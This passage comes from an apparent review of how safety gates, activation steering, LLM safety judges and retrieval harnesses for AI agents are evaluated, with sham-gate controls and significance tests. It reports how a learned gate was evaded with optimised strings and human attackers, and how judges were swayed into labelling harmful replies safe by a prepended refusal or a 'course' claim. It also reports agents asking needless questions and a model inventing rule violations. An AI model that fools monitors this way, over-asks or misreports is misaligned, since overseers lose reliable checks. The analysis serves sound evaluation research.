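| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
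| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

The study's digital results are better than its title suggests. In the digital tasks, the veto raised safety by 3 to 10 points for all four models, and only GLM and Terra had a large drop in task completion. In the household tasks, it clearly helped Gemini, seems to have hurt GLM, and made little difference to the other two.

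Two accidental repeats show how much these scores vary when nothing relevant changes. The study ran Qwen without forecasts three times, as the baseline for three different predictors, and its safety scores were 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4. Gemini's 2.7-point gain from the veto is not much larger than that 2-point spread. In the household tasks, Terra never used the forecast tool in the advisory arm, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower than with no forecasts available. The drop came from either chance or the presence of the unused tool.

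Agents seldom used the predictor's advice to correct an unsafe action. They consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of digital runs and changed their next action after 88% to 95% of the linked consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%. Some forecasts were falsely reassuring. One agent asked about a compliance report it was about to file, received a risk score of zero and filed the report. The benchmark then recorded a breach of access rules.

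The veto arm used about 850,000 tokens per digital task, 6.3 times as many as the arm without forecasts. In the household tasks, it used 3.15 times as many. No arm let the unguarded agent use those extra tokens to check its own work. The veto's gains could therefore come from good verdicts, helpful explanations, or just repeated interruptions and much more computation.

### Corrupting the explanation and reversing the verdict

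The study corrupted the forecasts in five ways to test whether the agent and the gate used their content. Four mainly affect the explanation, by deleting it, replacing it with unrelated text, garbling its key words, or substituting filler of about the same length. In these four arms the gate keeps the predictor's original judgement of whether an action is risky, although three of them remove the numerical risk score. The fifth, full inversion, also reverses the judgement, so the gate blocks actions the predictor rated safe and allows those it rated risky.

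A further arm replaces the forecast with evidence. It runs the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checks the result against the safety rules. These are the digital scores for Qwen:

| Arm | Verdict | Explanation | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | None | None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal veto | Original | Original | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | Original | Unrelated to the risk | 88.6 | 71.9 |
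| Full inversion | Reversed | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox check | From a trial of the action | From the trial | 84.7 | 78.3 |

When irrelevant text replaced the explanation, Qwen kept the whole safety gain, but its completion rate was 10.5 points lower than with the normal veto. The agent evidently could stay within the rules without the explanation but needed it to finish the work, probably because an agent that learns why an action was unacceptable can find an acceptable one sooner. This arm is not evidence against the gate's judgement, since it kept the original verdicts.

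Full inversion has the highest safety score in the table despite having the worst possible verdicts, almost certainly because it blocks more actions. If a gate normally blocks 10% of proposed actions, the inverted gate blocks the other 90%, and an agent that can hardly act breaks few rules. Under inversion, GLM scored 87.4 for safety and 19.8 for completion, while Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. A ranking based on safety adherence alone would put the inverted gate above the normal one on all three models.

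That result is strong evidence against using the safety score as the only measure, but it doesn't show that the gate's judgement is worthless. Reversing the gate changed both its verdicts and the number of blocks. Comparing the normal gate with a random gate that blocks at the same rate would separate the two effects, but the study has no such arm.

Gemini's results suggest that both the explanation and the verdict matter for some models. Deleting, replacing or garbling the explanation lowered Gemini's safety and completion compared with the normal veto. The sandbox check raised its safety from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion from 88.2 to 89.7, and more blocking alone would be unlikely to improve both. But for Qwen and GLM, the sandbox check did no better on safety than the ordinary forecasts.

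In one household run, a retry undid a correct verdict. The agent wanted to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching the strip off, which the simulation did not allow. When the agent proposed pouring again, the hazard had not changed, but the predictor rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the agent poured the water. If a gate blocks a dangerous proposal 80% of the time and judges each repeat independently, it has a 49% chance of letting through at least one of three identical proposals.

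### A factorial experiment with a sham gate

A sham gate is the counterpart of a placebo, and it imitates more of the real gate than its blocking rate. Ludvig included one in *Factorial Ablation for Causal Isolation of Runtime Alignment Mechanisms in Autonomous AI*, an experiment of 11,700 trials. Its factorial design tested every combination of four types of gate, two ways of generating temptations and two states of a ledger. The real gate is a small learned classifier.

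In the headline result, gate type was the dominant factor in the outcome, with a partial eta squared of 0.924, a very strong effect. Partial eta squared is the variation due to one factor as a share of that variation plus the unexplained remainder. Here it pools the differences among all the gate types, and even a gate that blocked everything would differ enormously from having no gate. Assessing the gate's judgement requires the difference between the real gate and the sham in both harmful and useful actions, which the pooled statistic doesn't show.

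The classifier also caught 99.4% of 720 harmful requests it had not seen, from three public benchmarks, but a gate that blocks everything would catch 100%. Ludvig's test with reworded requests is more informative. On trials without trigger words, the learned gate detected 88.4% and a keyword filter detected none, so the gate responds to more than vocabulary. The test still needs harmless requests in the same style, to show whether the gate lets them pass.

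Evasion of the gate reached 94% with automatically optimised strings of text, 46% with a language model as the attacker and 51.3% with human testers, so the gate at least does not block everything.

Ludvig deposited the paper on Zenodo, an open repository that doesn't review submissions, and reports two independent replications. The design is a good model for other studies, but the number of trials and the size of the pooled effect are weak evidence that this gate has judgement. Ludvig presents the method, not the gate's robustness, as the contribution.

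### Random and reversed changes inside the model

Research on models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, has produced stricter controls. Researchers can steer a model by adding a chosen pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the activations at one layer. In a gated version, they add the direction only when a classifier predicts a mistake from the activations. As a control, they can keep the gate and replace the direction with one that carries no information about the mistake.

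Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, applied this to the choice a model makes before using a tool. It can answer directly, call the tool, ask for missing information or decline. A classifier they call a router decides when to intervene. Behind the same router, they tested the intended direction, the same direction with its sign reversed, and random directions of the same size. The table gives the net gain in correct decisions on the test questions:

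| Model | Intended direction | Reversed | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | +55 | +14 | +14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +79 | +16 | +25 on average, at most +50 |
| Mistral-7B | +12 | +19 | +29 on average |

On Mistral, the intended push produced a gain of 12 over no intervention, but a random push of the same size and a push in the opposite direction both did better. A comparison with no intervention alone would have counted the gain as a success. On a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random directions matched or beat the intended one.

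Even a push in a random direction can produce a net gain, because the router selects cases where the model is usually wrong. For Phi-3.5-mini, it selected 200 wrong decisions and 93 right ones, so a disturbance could correct more decisions than it could spoil. The intended direction corrected 107 of the 200 and spoiled 52 of the 93. Part of any gain over the raw model therefore comes from the router's selection of cases, and part from the direction. Comparing the intended direction with the random arm, which uses the same router, isolates the direction's effect.

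For three newer models, Li and Li fixed the analysis in advance and used 59 random directions each. The intended direction beat all 59 on every model, giving a p-value of 1/60, or 0.017, the smallest possible with 59 comparisons. On two of the models, this still did not establish a useful repair. On Qwen3-4B, the change moved 37 wrong decisions to the right action and 27 to a different wrong one, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

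Reversing an intervention's direction is a much fairer control than reversing a gate's verdicts. Changing the sign doesn't change the router, so the intervention still applies to the same cases at the same strength. Reversing the verdicts changes which actions the gate blocks and usually how many.

### A control that does nothing

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask needless questions. For example, when a user asks for the draft addressed to Sam to be sent and only one such draft exists, the agent asks which draft the user means. Their gate uses two signals from the model's activations and intervenes only when these indicate that the model represents the request as clear but is about to ask anyway. The intervention pushes the model towards acting.

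With no intervention, Qwen2.5-3B had 91, 86 and 95 failures in three sets of 200 episodes. The gated push cut these to 24, 17 and 16, while the agent asked only two to four fewer legitimate questions per set. It also beat a simple prompt telling the agent not to ask unnecessary questions, which raised the number of times a simulated supervisor had to step in.

The random control is less convincing. Their method moves the model's position along a direction from the average for asking to the average for acting. The two averages nearly coincide along a random direction, so the method hardly moves the model. The random arm flipped none of 74 needless questions at the chosen layer of Qwen2.5-3B, but so small a movement would be expected to flip none. The headline figure for the intended direction, 97%, also comes from a stronger dose than any random direction received. The intended direction flipped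 20% at the milder dose used for the controls.

Zavattari and colleagues acknowledge that this arm shows only that switching the intervention on does not itself change the decision. Li and Li's random directions, which matched the intended direction in size, produced gains of up to 50 decisions. With a control that barely changes the model, they would have missed this effect and attributed the whole gain to the intended direction.

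Another of their controls proved too strong to serve as a sham. It used the difference between the model's activations when instructed always to ask and when instructed never to ask. On Qwen2.5-3B it had no effect behind the gate, but on gemma-2-2b it cut the supervisor's burden by 89%, compared with 63% for the intended direction. The control direction clearly carried information about the decision, so on gemma-2-2b it was an active control.

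Zavattari and colleagues conclude that the selectivity comes from the gate and that the best push varies from model to model. Swapping directions behind one gate supports the second claim, but testing the first requires an ungated arm that applies the same push in every case. If the model still asked legitimate questions in that arm, the gate would have contributed little. A permanent change to gemma's weights, trained at the layers around the causal site, suggests what an ungated push could do. The edited model acted on all 100 clear requests and all 100 ambiguous ones, so its perfect score on clear requests came from never asking. This is only weak evidence, because retraining differs from a temporary push and the same kind of edit kept most legitimate questions on Qwen2.5-3B.

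### Building a fair sham

These studies suggest what a sham gate for an ordinary agent has to match.

| Feature to match | What happens if it differs |
|---|---|
| How often the gate blocks, and at which steps | The gate that blocks more looks safer, and early blocks may do more damage than late ones |
| Delay before the verdict | A slower arm may run out of time or find that conditions have changed |
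| Length and tone of the feedback | Extra text may prompt the agent to reconsider, or distract it |
| Chances to revise | One arm gets more attempts at the task |

The hospital could build a sham gate from the real gate's records. It would run the gated agent on 100 reports in a sandbox and record, for each run, when the gate blocked an action, how long the gate took and how much it wrote. It would then shuffle these schedules among reports of similar length and type, so that the sham gate interrupts the agent on each report using the schedule recorded for a different one. The sham gate's message would be as long as the real one but would say only that the action did not pass review and that the agent should check it and try again.

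Shuffling keeps the number of scheduled blocks the same, which a gate that blocks at random at each step would not guarantee once the runs diverge. Some runs will end before all their scheduled blocks occur, so the hospital should also report how many blocks each arm delivered. It must keep the sham arm in the sandbox because a sham gate lets real leaks through.

In a hypothetical example, the raw agent produces 70 correct reports, 73 with the sham gate and 75 with the real one. Interruption and a second look would then account for three of the five extra correct reports, and the real gate's judgement about which reports to interrupt would account for the other two. If the agent produced only 66 correct reports with the sham gate, interruption would reduce the number of correct reports by four and the real gate's judgement would add nine, more than the gain of five over the raw agent suggests.

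A single shuffle can score well by chance, particularly if the real gate blocked only a few dozen actions. Repeating the sham arm with new shuffles shows how widely an uninformed gate's score varies. If the real gate beats all of 19 shuffles, the p-value is 1/20, which just meets the usual 5% level.

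## Can the measurement itself create the gain?

Even with a sham gate and a matched budget, a comparison can show a gain that isn't there. The scoring may favour the wrapped arm, the analysis may count lucky second attempts as recoveries, or the sample may be too small to tell an effect from chance.

### Judges that react to style

Many studies use a language model to judge whether an answer is safe. Wrappers often change an answer's wording as well as its content, for instance by adding a warning or an opening refusal. A judge that responds to the wording will then score the wrapped and baseline answers differently even if both give the same harmful information.

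Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, measured this on 600 existing replies, half of them harmful and half refusals. They added a fixed piece of text before or after each reply, without changing the reply itself, and had eight judges score both versions. The two additions were an opening refusal and a claim that the material was for a university course. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies that a judge labelled unsafe without the addition but safe with it. The second column gives how often three scorings of identical text disagreed.

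| Judge | Disagrees with itself | Opening refusal | Course claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter grading prompt | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Suppose a wrapper only makes the model open its harmful replies with a refusal, so 50 of every 100 replies are harmful with or without the wrapper. If GPT-4o-mini flags all 50 without the wrapper, it will flag about 40 with it. The measured harm rate will then fall by about 10 percentage points, even though the wrapper prevented no harmful replies.

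Repeated scoring hardly helps. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, the 19.9% fell only to 18.2%. A shorter grading prompt, which told the same judge model to ignore tone and framing and grade only harmful content, cut the original figure to 1.7%. But the original prompt had also told the judge to grade content and to count a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe, so an evaluator can't assume that such instructions have removed the bias.

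The additions barely affected most of the judges, and the largest effects came from additions that make a claim. Purely tonal additions changed about 2% of correct verdicts from the two most vulnerable judges. The bias can also make a wrapper look worse. A closing warning led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful replies that it had missed before, and it still flagged all the harmful replies it had caught without the warning. An evaluator can check for bias in either direction by adding the wrapper's stock phrases to the raw model's answers and scoring them again.

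Even when a wrapper improves the answers, the judge can overstate the gain. Afrasyab had two judges score the clinical wrapper on the same 1,200 pairs of answers. The share of unsafe answers fell by 24.7 points according to GPT-5.4-nano and by 13.1 according to Claude Sonnet 5. Among 3,534 answers that both judges scored, GPT-5.4-nano alone called 1,147 unsafe and Sonnet alone called 15 unsafe. Two doctors who saw neither verdict reviewed 46 answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged, and they agreed with Sonnet on all 46.

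Strictness alone can't explain the larger gain. Suppose 20% of raw answers and 10% of wrapped ones are truly unsafe, and a judge flags all of these plus 40% of the safe answers in each arm. The measured unsafe rates are then 52% and 46%, so a 10-point gain shrinks to 6. If Sonnet's labels are right, GPT-5.4-nano must have wrongly flagged more safe answers in the raw arm than in the wrapped one, perhaps because it treated a confident tone as overconfidence.

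The wrapper does change what the models do. Afrasyab tested control prompts that had the same section headings as the wrapper but different instructions. When a control prompt told the model to commit to an answer, GPT-5.4-nano judged 79.8% of answers unsafe, compared with 22.9% for the wrapper. The headings alone therefore don't lead GPT-5.4-nano to judge answers safe.

The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. In a sample of 120 answers balanced across models and prompts, GPT-5.4-nano rated 44% unsafe, while a majority of the doctors rated only 6.7% unsafe. If the doctors are right and that sample is typical, there were probably too few unsafe answers for the rate to fall by 24.7 points.

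Changing the scoring rule can matter as much as changing the judge. Yuan (2026), in *Logical AI OS*, tested a layer that reads the explicit requests in a prompt, such as a minimum length, checks whether the answer meets them and repairs it if not. For each of 90 prompts on which the raw answer had triggered a repair, two AI annotators, a Claude model and a GPT model, saw the raw answer beside up to three repaired ones, with the sources hidden, and selected every answer they found acceptable. The table counts the prompts on which an annotator accepted only repaired answers, then those on which it accepted only the raw one.

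| Annotator | Original labels | With the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 49 to 7 | 43 to 3 |
| GPT | 18 to 12 | 19 to 0 |

Yuan added the length rule after seeing which answers came from which arm. The rule treats any answer shorter than the user required as unacceptable, and applying it cancelled all 12 of GPT's preferences for the raw model. The rule is defensible because the users had asked for that length, but it also scores answers on something the layer enforces. GPT's original 18 to 12 preference for the layer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36), and Yuan calls the whole comparison exploratory.

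The layer also had up to three chances to produce an acceptable answer, while the raw model had one. The layer's answers met more of the stated requirements but were not better overall. When Yuan compared each repair method separately with the raw answer, the counts from Claude's original labels were 30 to 26, 33 to 25 and 16 to 8, none of them a clear win. In a separate blind rating of 60 answers, 57 of the raw answers were rated usable, compared with 36 after the layer had the model rewrite them in full.

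### Metrics a gate satisfies by design

A metric can also favour a gate that automatically produces whatever the metric counts. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, compared two ways of applying a bank's policy to 300 synthetic cases. In the baseline arm, the model Llama 3.1 70B read the policy and decided each case itself. The other arm added checks on the model's reasoning and software gates that decided clear cases from fixed thresholds. Both arms could defer a case to a human reviewer. A checklist scored each deferral for specific detail and for explanation, and a deferral scoring below 0.3 on either counted as vacuous.

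The share of deferrals that were vacuous fell from 0.273 to 0.074. But the gates generate their deferrals from templates, and the scoring gives every template full marks without applying the checklist. Among the deferrals the model itself wrote in the gated arm, the vacuous share was about 0.41.

Template deferrals can produce such a fall without any change in the model. The baseline's rate of 0.273 and its standard error are consistent with 3 vacuous deferrals out of 11. Adding 30 template deferrals that all receive full marks would lower the rate to 3 out of 41, or 0.073, even if the model wrote the same explanations.

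De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González describe 0.41 as comparable to the baseline, although it is about 50% higher. With so few deferrals, chance could explain the difference, but that doesn't show the two rates are similar. The model's deferrals in the gated arm also concern different cases, because the gates had already decided some of the clear ones. A fair comparison would score the model's explanations on the same cases in both arms.

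The small numbers also weaken the main result. The fall from 0.273 to 0.074 has a p-value of 0.16 after correction for multiple tests, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.51 to a rise of 0.06. The fall was statistically significant only in a version of the test that removed information from the case files.

The templates may still be useful to a reviewer. One sample states how complete the file is, what threshold it missed and what would resolve the case, and it would pass the checklist on its merits. The bank gets more informative deferrals, but the study provides no evidence that the model explains itself better. Its authors attribute the improvement to the gates.

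Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 90.9%, but this measure also favored the gates, because the study's correct answers come from rules about risk, regulatory flags and completeness, the same variables the gates use. Yet the gates decided only 32.7% of cases, so even if they corrected a wrong answer in every one, at least 16 of the 49 points must have come from the other cases. In the gated arm, the model generated three candidate decisions per case and had to redo weak arguments, so extra computation may explain part of the gain in those other cases.

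In the extreme case, a wrapper can satisfy a metric by blocking or deleting everything. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, tested ways to stop a model from deferring to mistaken beliefs and irrelevant preferences stored in its memory of a user. Deleting all the memories gave the lowest error rate, mainly because two of the three tasks measure misuse of a memory, and a model can't misuse a memory it doesn't have. But on tasks that need the memories, deletion left Llama 3.1 8B with an average accuracy of 13.5%, compared with 44.0% for a gate that decides whether to keep, rewrite or drop each memory.

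A guardrail can even pass a test when there was nothing to prevent. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to improve the software around an agent, using only records in which the agent had broken no rule. The right response was to change nothing, but the model sometimes invented a violation and proposed a guardrail against it. With a single attempt, it did this only if the records showed a rule-like pattern, the list of rules was open-ended and the instructions assumed that failures had occurred. The guardrail would pass a test that checks only whether the failure is absent afterwards, but a raw arm would show that the failure rate was already zero.

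One check is to work out the score of a gate that always returns the same message. If the hospital measures the share of blocks that cite a rule, a gate that cites rule 1 in every message scores 100%.

### Failures that a second attempt would have fixed

Some evaluations run the wrapper only on cases that the raw model failed. Every change in outcome then looks like a recovery, because the selected cases include no successes that the wrapper could turn into failures.

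Suppose the hospital's raw agent always gets 60 of its 100 reports right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. A first run produces about 70 correct reports and 30 failures, ten of them from the variable group. If the hospital reruns those 30 failures with no gate, about five will come out right, an apparent recovery rate of 17%. With up to three attempts at each failure, almost nine will come out right, a rate of 29%.

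The rerun shows how much of the gate's gain would have happened without it. If a gate with one retry recovers 12 of the 30 failures, and the raw agent recovers five on the rerun, the gate has added about seven. Alternatively, the hospital can rerun all 100 reports in both arms. A second raw run would then recover five failures but lose about five of the 70 earlier successes, so its net gain would be zero, as it was when Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex twice with GPT-5.

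The safety of a model's answers to the same item commonly varies between runs. Afrasyab generated answers to 40 clinical items five times with two models, and the five safety labels agreed in only 68% of cases. The average gain from the wrapper was stable across the five runs, but a researcher who reran only the items with unsafe answers in one run would have gotten some safe answers without any wrapper.

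If the experimenter turns off random variation in the model's output, repeating the same prompt should give the same answer, so a plain rerun can't serve as a control. Yuan's models ran this way, so the control was a general message asking the model to answer again and meet every requirement, without saying which one it had missed. Over 329 prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model, this message gained 12 fully compliant answers and lost 10, while the governance layer gained 57 and lost 3. A second attempt therefore explains little of the layer's gain on stated requirements. The layer also controlled the answer's length during writing, so the comparison doesn't show that the gain came from telling the model what it had missed.

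Agents can also correct themselves within a single run. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents on web and desktop tasks and identified 1,403 errors. The agents resolved 725 of them, or 52%, without outside help, often within a few steps. The rate was 33% in one collection of tasks and 55% in the other, so a base rate from one setting may be wrong for another. If a monitor flagged every error but never intervened, crediting it with each later correction would give it a recovery rate of 52%. This rate doesn't measure task success, because an agent can correct an error and still fail the task.

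A stricter control splits one run in two at the moment of intervention. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent outdated or missing information during simulated household tasks. They then continued each run twice from the same state, with and without a fresh look at the surroundings. The history and settings were identical and the model's output had no random variation, so any difference in the result came from the fresh look. Comparing the pairs shows how often the fresh look turned a failure into a success (the recovery rate) and how often it turned a success into a failure (the damage rate).

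Xiao and colleagues used these pairs to train a rule for deciding when the agent should look again. On new tasks, the rule raised the success rate over 300 runs from 70.33% to 73.33%, a net gain of nine successes. The runs covered 75 tasks under four conditions, and seven of the nine came from the condition with the most outdated information. The researchers had planted the errors, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would need the rule in ordinary use.

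### Gains too small for the sample

When a paired comparison shows a net gain of only a few cases, McNemar's exact test can show how easily chance could produce it. The test uses only the cases on which the two arms differ. If the wrapper makes no difference, each of those cases is as likely to be a gain as a loss.

In Johnson and Naimi's CHI-Bench study, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained five tasks in prior authorization with the governance procedure and lost none. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability that all five changes would be gains is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or 3.1%, which is the one-sided p-value. The two-sided p-value also counts the opposite result, five losses and no gains, so it is 1/16, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

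A one-sided test is legitimate only if the researcher chose it before seeing the data and would treat any number of losses as no effect. Wrappers often do harm, so a two-sided test is the safer choice. Zhou and colleagues used one in their judge study for the stricter grading prompt. Under that prompt, an opening refusal changed five verdicts from unsafe to safe and none from safe to unsafe, and they report p = 0.062.

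For b gains and c losses, with n = b + c and m the smaller of the two, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ,

up to a maximum of 1. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. The hospital's invented gate had 12 gains and 7 losses in 100 reports, which gives p = 0.36, so the trial would not establish its five-point gain. If 12% and 7% were the true rates, the hospital would need to run just under 600 reports in both arms to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

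Kimi 2.7-code, another model in the CHI-Bench study, also gained five tasks and lost none. Both models worked on the same 25 tasks, so their results are not independent, and pooling them into ten gains and no losses (p = 0.002) would overstate the evidence. For this reason, *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026), a study of how models stored at lower numerical precision recover from tool failures, recommends treating the task as the unit of evidence. Several planted faults in one task don't count as several independent cases, and repeating a run that has no random variation only checks that it is reproducible. By that standard, Xiao and colleagues' sample is closer to 75 than to 300.

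A good raw model makes the sample problem much worse. If each arm runs on different cases, the number needed per arm is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the wrapper. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level. In each row of this table, the wrapper halves the failure rate:

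| Failure rate without the wrapper | With the wrapper | Cases needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | about 120 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 3% | 1.5% | about 1,530 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |

Running both arms on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If the wrapper cuts failures from 10% to 5% without causing any new ones, about 160 paired cases are enough. Pairing helps less when the model's answers vary from run to run, because chance then adds both gains and losses. Using deliberately difficult cases can also reduce the number needed by making failures more common, but the gain measured on them doesn't apply to ordinary work.

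Sharma and colleagues' memory study avoids several of these problems. It compared every defence on the same 250 items and used exact McNemar tests. Before any judge scored an answer, the researchers recorded their main comparison in a dated plan. They would compare answers to factual questions with and without the gate, while altering the model's activations to make it more inclined to agree with the user. A researcher who chooses the main comparison after scoring can pick whichever one happened to favour the gate.

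The gate also reduced agreement with false beliefs when the researchers did not change the activations. The reduction was significant for 11 of 12 combinations of model and judge, after correction for testing several defences. Sharma and colleagues call this result exploratory because they had not planned the comparison. One of the three judges was the same model that sorted memories for the gate, so they report the other two judges' results alongside that judge's.

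Sharma and colleagues also tested a second intervention, which altered the activations to make the model less inclined to agree. Adding it to the gate on Llama 3.1 8B lowered the average error rate from 35.8% to 31.3%. On the 149 items that they could compare directly, one judge recorded 14 improvements and 6 losses (p = 0.12), another recorded 15 and 6 (p = 0.08), and the third recorded 10 and 7 (p = 0.63). They therefore do not claim that the intervention helps. They ran 600 tests of it across models, defences, tasks and judges. If it had no effect anywhere, a 5% threshold could still produce up to 30 significant results by chance. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 600 tests showed a significant reduction in errors.

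## How often do claimed improvements survive a stronger baseline?

A claimed improvement is a difference between two scores, so its size depends on the baseline as much as on the wrapper. In this invented example, a wrapped system makes good decisions in 88% of cases and only the baseline changes:

| Baseline | Good decisions | Reported gain (points) | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|---|
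| Last year's raw model | 70% | +18 | The new model and the wrapper together beat the old model |
| Current raw model | 84% | +4 | Adding the wrapper to the current model improves its decisions |
| Current model with one added sentence | 87% | +1 | The wrapper does slightly better than a small change to the prompt |
| Current model with a matched budget | 88% | 0 | The wrapper does no better than a plain use of the same computation |

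All four gains are correct for the same system, although 14 of the 18 points in the first row come from the newer model. Despite the zero in the last row, the wrapper is still of some use because it beats the current raw model by four points, but a buyer could get those four points without it. The one-point gain would also be very hard to establish, because each arm would need about 17,000 cases if the two arms ran on different cases.

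### A regulator's harness against three baselines

A study from Flinders University in South Australia shows how much a real gain can shrink. Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Is the Contract*, tested ten models from five companies on 146 questions about regulated public services, such as court procedure, housing and mental-health crises. Each model answered every question under four conditions:

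- With the model only, it received the question and a general prompt.
- With generic retrieval, it also received passages from a search of government sources.
- With strong hybrid retrieval, the search combined two methods and reordered the results.
- With the harness, it received passages from a register of 951 approved sources and instructions chosen to suit the topic and risk of the question. It also had to fill in a form stating, among other things, whether it was refusing and whether a person should review the answer.

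An answer passed if it earned at least 66% of the marks on the question's rubric. These are the results for all ten models together, with 1,460 answers per condition:

| Condition | Answers that passed | Harness's gain (points) | Answers that cited a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 23.3% | +54.8 | 0.5% |
| Generic retrieval | 62.4% | +15.7 | 60.5% |
| Strong hybrid retrieval | 61.9% | +16.2 | 60.4% |
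| Harness | 78.1% | | 76.8% |

Generic retrieval was marginally the strongest baseline. It accounts for 39 of the 55 points that the harness gains over the model alone. The remaining 15.7 points are still a large gain and probably not due to chance.

It is less clear that the harness's rules produced those 15.7 points, because the harness had information that the retrieval arms lacked. Its search favored the sources that the benchmark lists as correct for each question. For 43 of the 146 questions, the harness also added instructions that depended on the benchmark's own labels, such as whether the right response was a refusal. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues disclose this and describe the added text as guidance on filling in the form. Across all 146 questions, the harness made the ten models agree more about which questions to refuse. When the researchers repeated this analysis on the 103 questions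 without the added instructions, agreement was slightly lower with the harness than without it.

The topic instructions may explain another part of the gain. On Indigenous data governance, 82.5% of answers passed with the harness and 23.8% with generic retrieval. The eight questions on this topic produced about a fifth of the harness's total gain over generic retrieval. The harness prompts the model to cover Indigenous data sovereignty, consent and custodianship, while the study did not allow such principles in the retrieval prompts. Adding the same few lines to the retrieval prompt as an active control might have closed much of the gap. On questions about access to services in other languages, where the harness had no comparable advantage, generic retrieval did slightly better (81.7% against 80.8%).

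The scoring may also favour the harness's answer format. In the three conditions with sources, the pass rate is within two points of the share of answers that cite something. If the rubric gives marks for citing a source, a harness that requires citations will score higher even when the advice is no better. According to the study's checker, the retrieved evidence supported on average only about 27% of the citations in a harnessed answer, and only 6.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The checker ran only in the harness arm, so there is no comparable figure for the retrieval arms.

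The refusal scoring is more clearly biased. Claude Opus 4.7 appeared to refuse 92.9% of 56 harmless questions without the harness and none with it. In the harness arm, a script read the refusal field on a form the model had filled in. The raw model had no form, so the script searched its answers for phrases such as "I cannot" and "not appropriate". An answer that admitted one gap and then dealt with the question would count as a refusal. Only 14.8% of Opus's 142 recorded refusals offered no source, referral or helpful context, so many may have been cautious answers. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose applying the keyword search to every arm.

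In a separate test, four models received requests for fake official documents, such as an eviction notice. The models produced the fake in 16 of 119 cases on their own, 12 with hybrid retrieval, 8 with generic retrieval and 4 with the harness. The reported fourfold reduction is correct relative to the models alone. The reduction relative to generic retrieval is twofold, and a net difference of four cases can't reach significance in an exact paired test.

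The harness did worse than retrieval when Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues planted false statements in six source documents. Two models repeated the false statement in 2 of 12 answers with the harness and in 1 of 12 with either kind of retrieval. These numbers are tiny, but the researchers plausibly suggest that a weaker model relies on the sources because the harness presents them as authoritative. A revised harness with a list of warning signs had no failures on the same documents.

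The study is therefore good evidence that the whole system answers these questions better than the model alone, but weaker evidence that the policy gate and the form add much to retrieval. A fairer comparison would give the retrieval arm the same preferred sources and topic instructions, and score both arms by the same reading of the text. Some of the study's summary figures also differ from its tables. For example, the introduction reports a gain of 75 points on Indigenous data governance, while the table shows gains of 50 over the model alone and 65 over hybrid retrieval.

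### Fields that have counted their weak baselines

No one seems to have counted how many safety wrappers keep their gains against a stronger baseline. Among the agent studies described earlier, specialised hacking harnesses kept a lead of 5 to 10 points over a plain coding agent, while evolved harnesses lost their lead when compared with repeated attempts. Researchers in two other fields have systematically reviewed their literature to see whether claimed improvements survive stronger baselines.

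*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) compared a decade of published results in search engine research with the scores from TREC, an evaluation in which research groups run their systems on shared documents and queries. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but their baselines frequently scored below the median of the original TREC systems. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a shorter paper by the same researchers that year, reports that only three of 108 papers published between 1998 and 2008 contained results that beat the best original automatic system on the same collection. Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, outscored all but four of the results published later on one widely used collection.

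Each paper could report a real gain while the field made no progress, because the next paper started again from a low baseline. If several papers each raise a score from 0.20 to 0.23, each reports a 15% improvement, but the best available system still scores 0.30.

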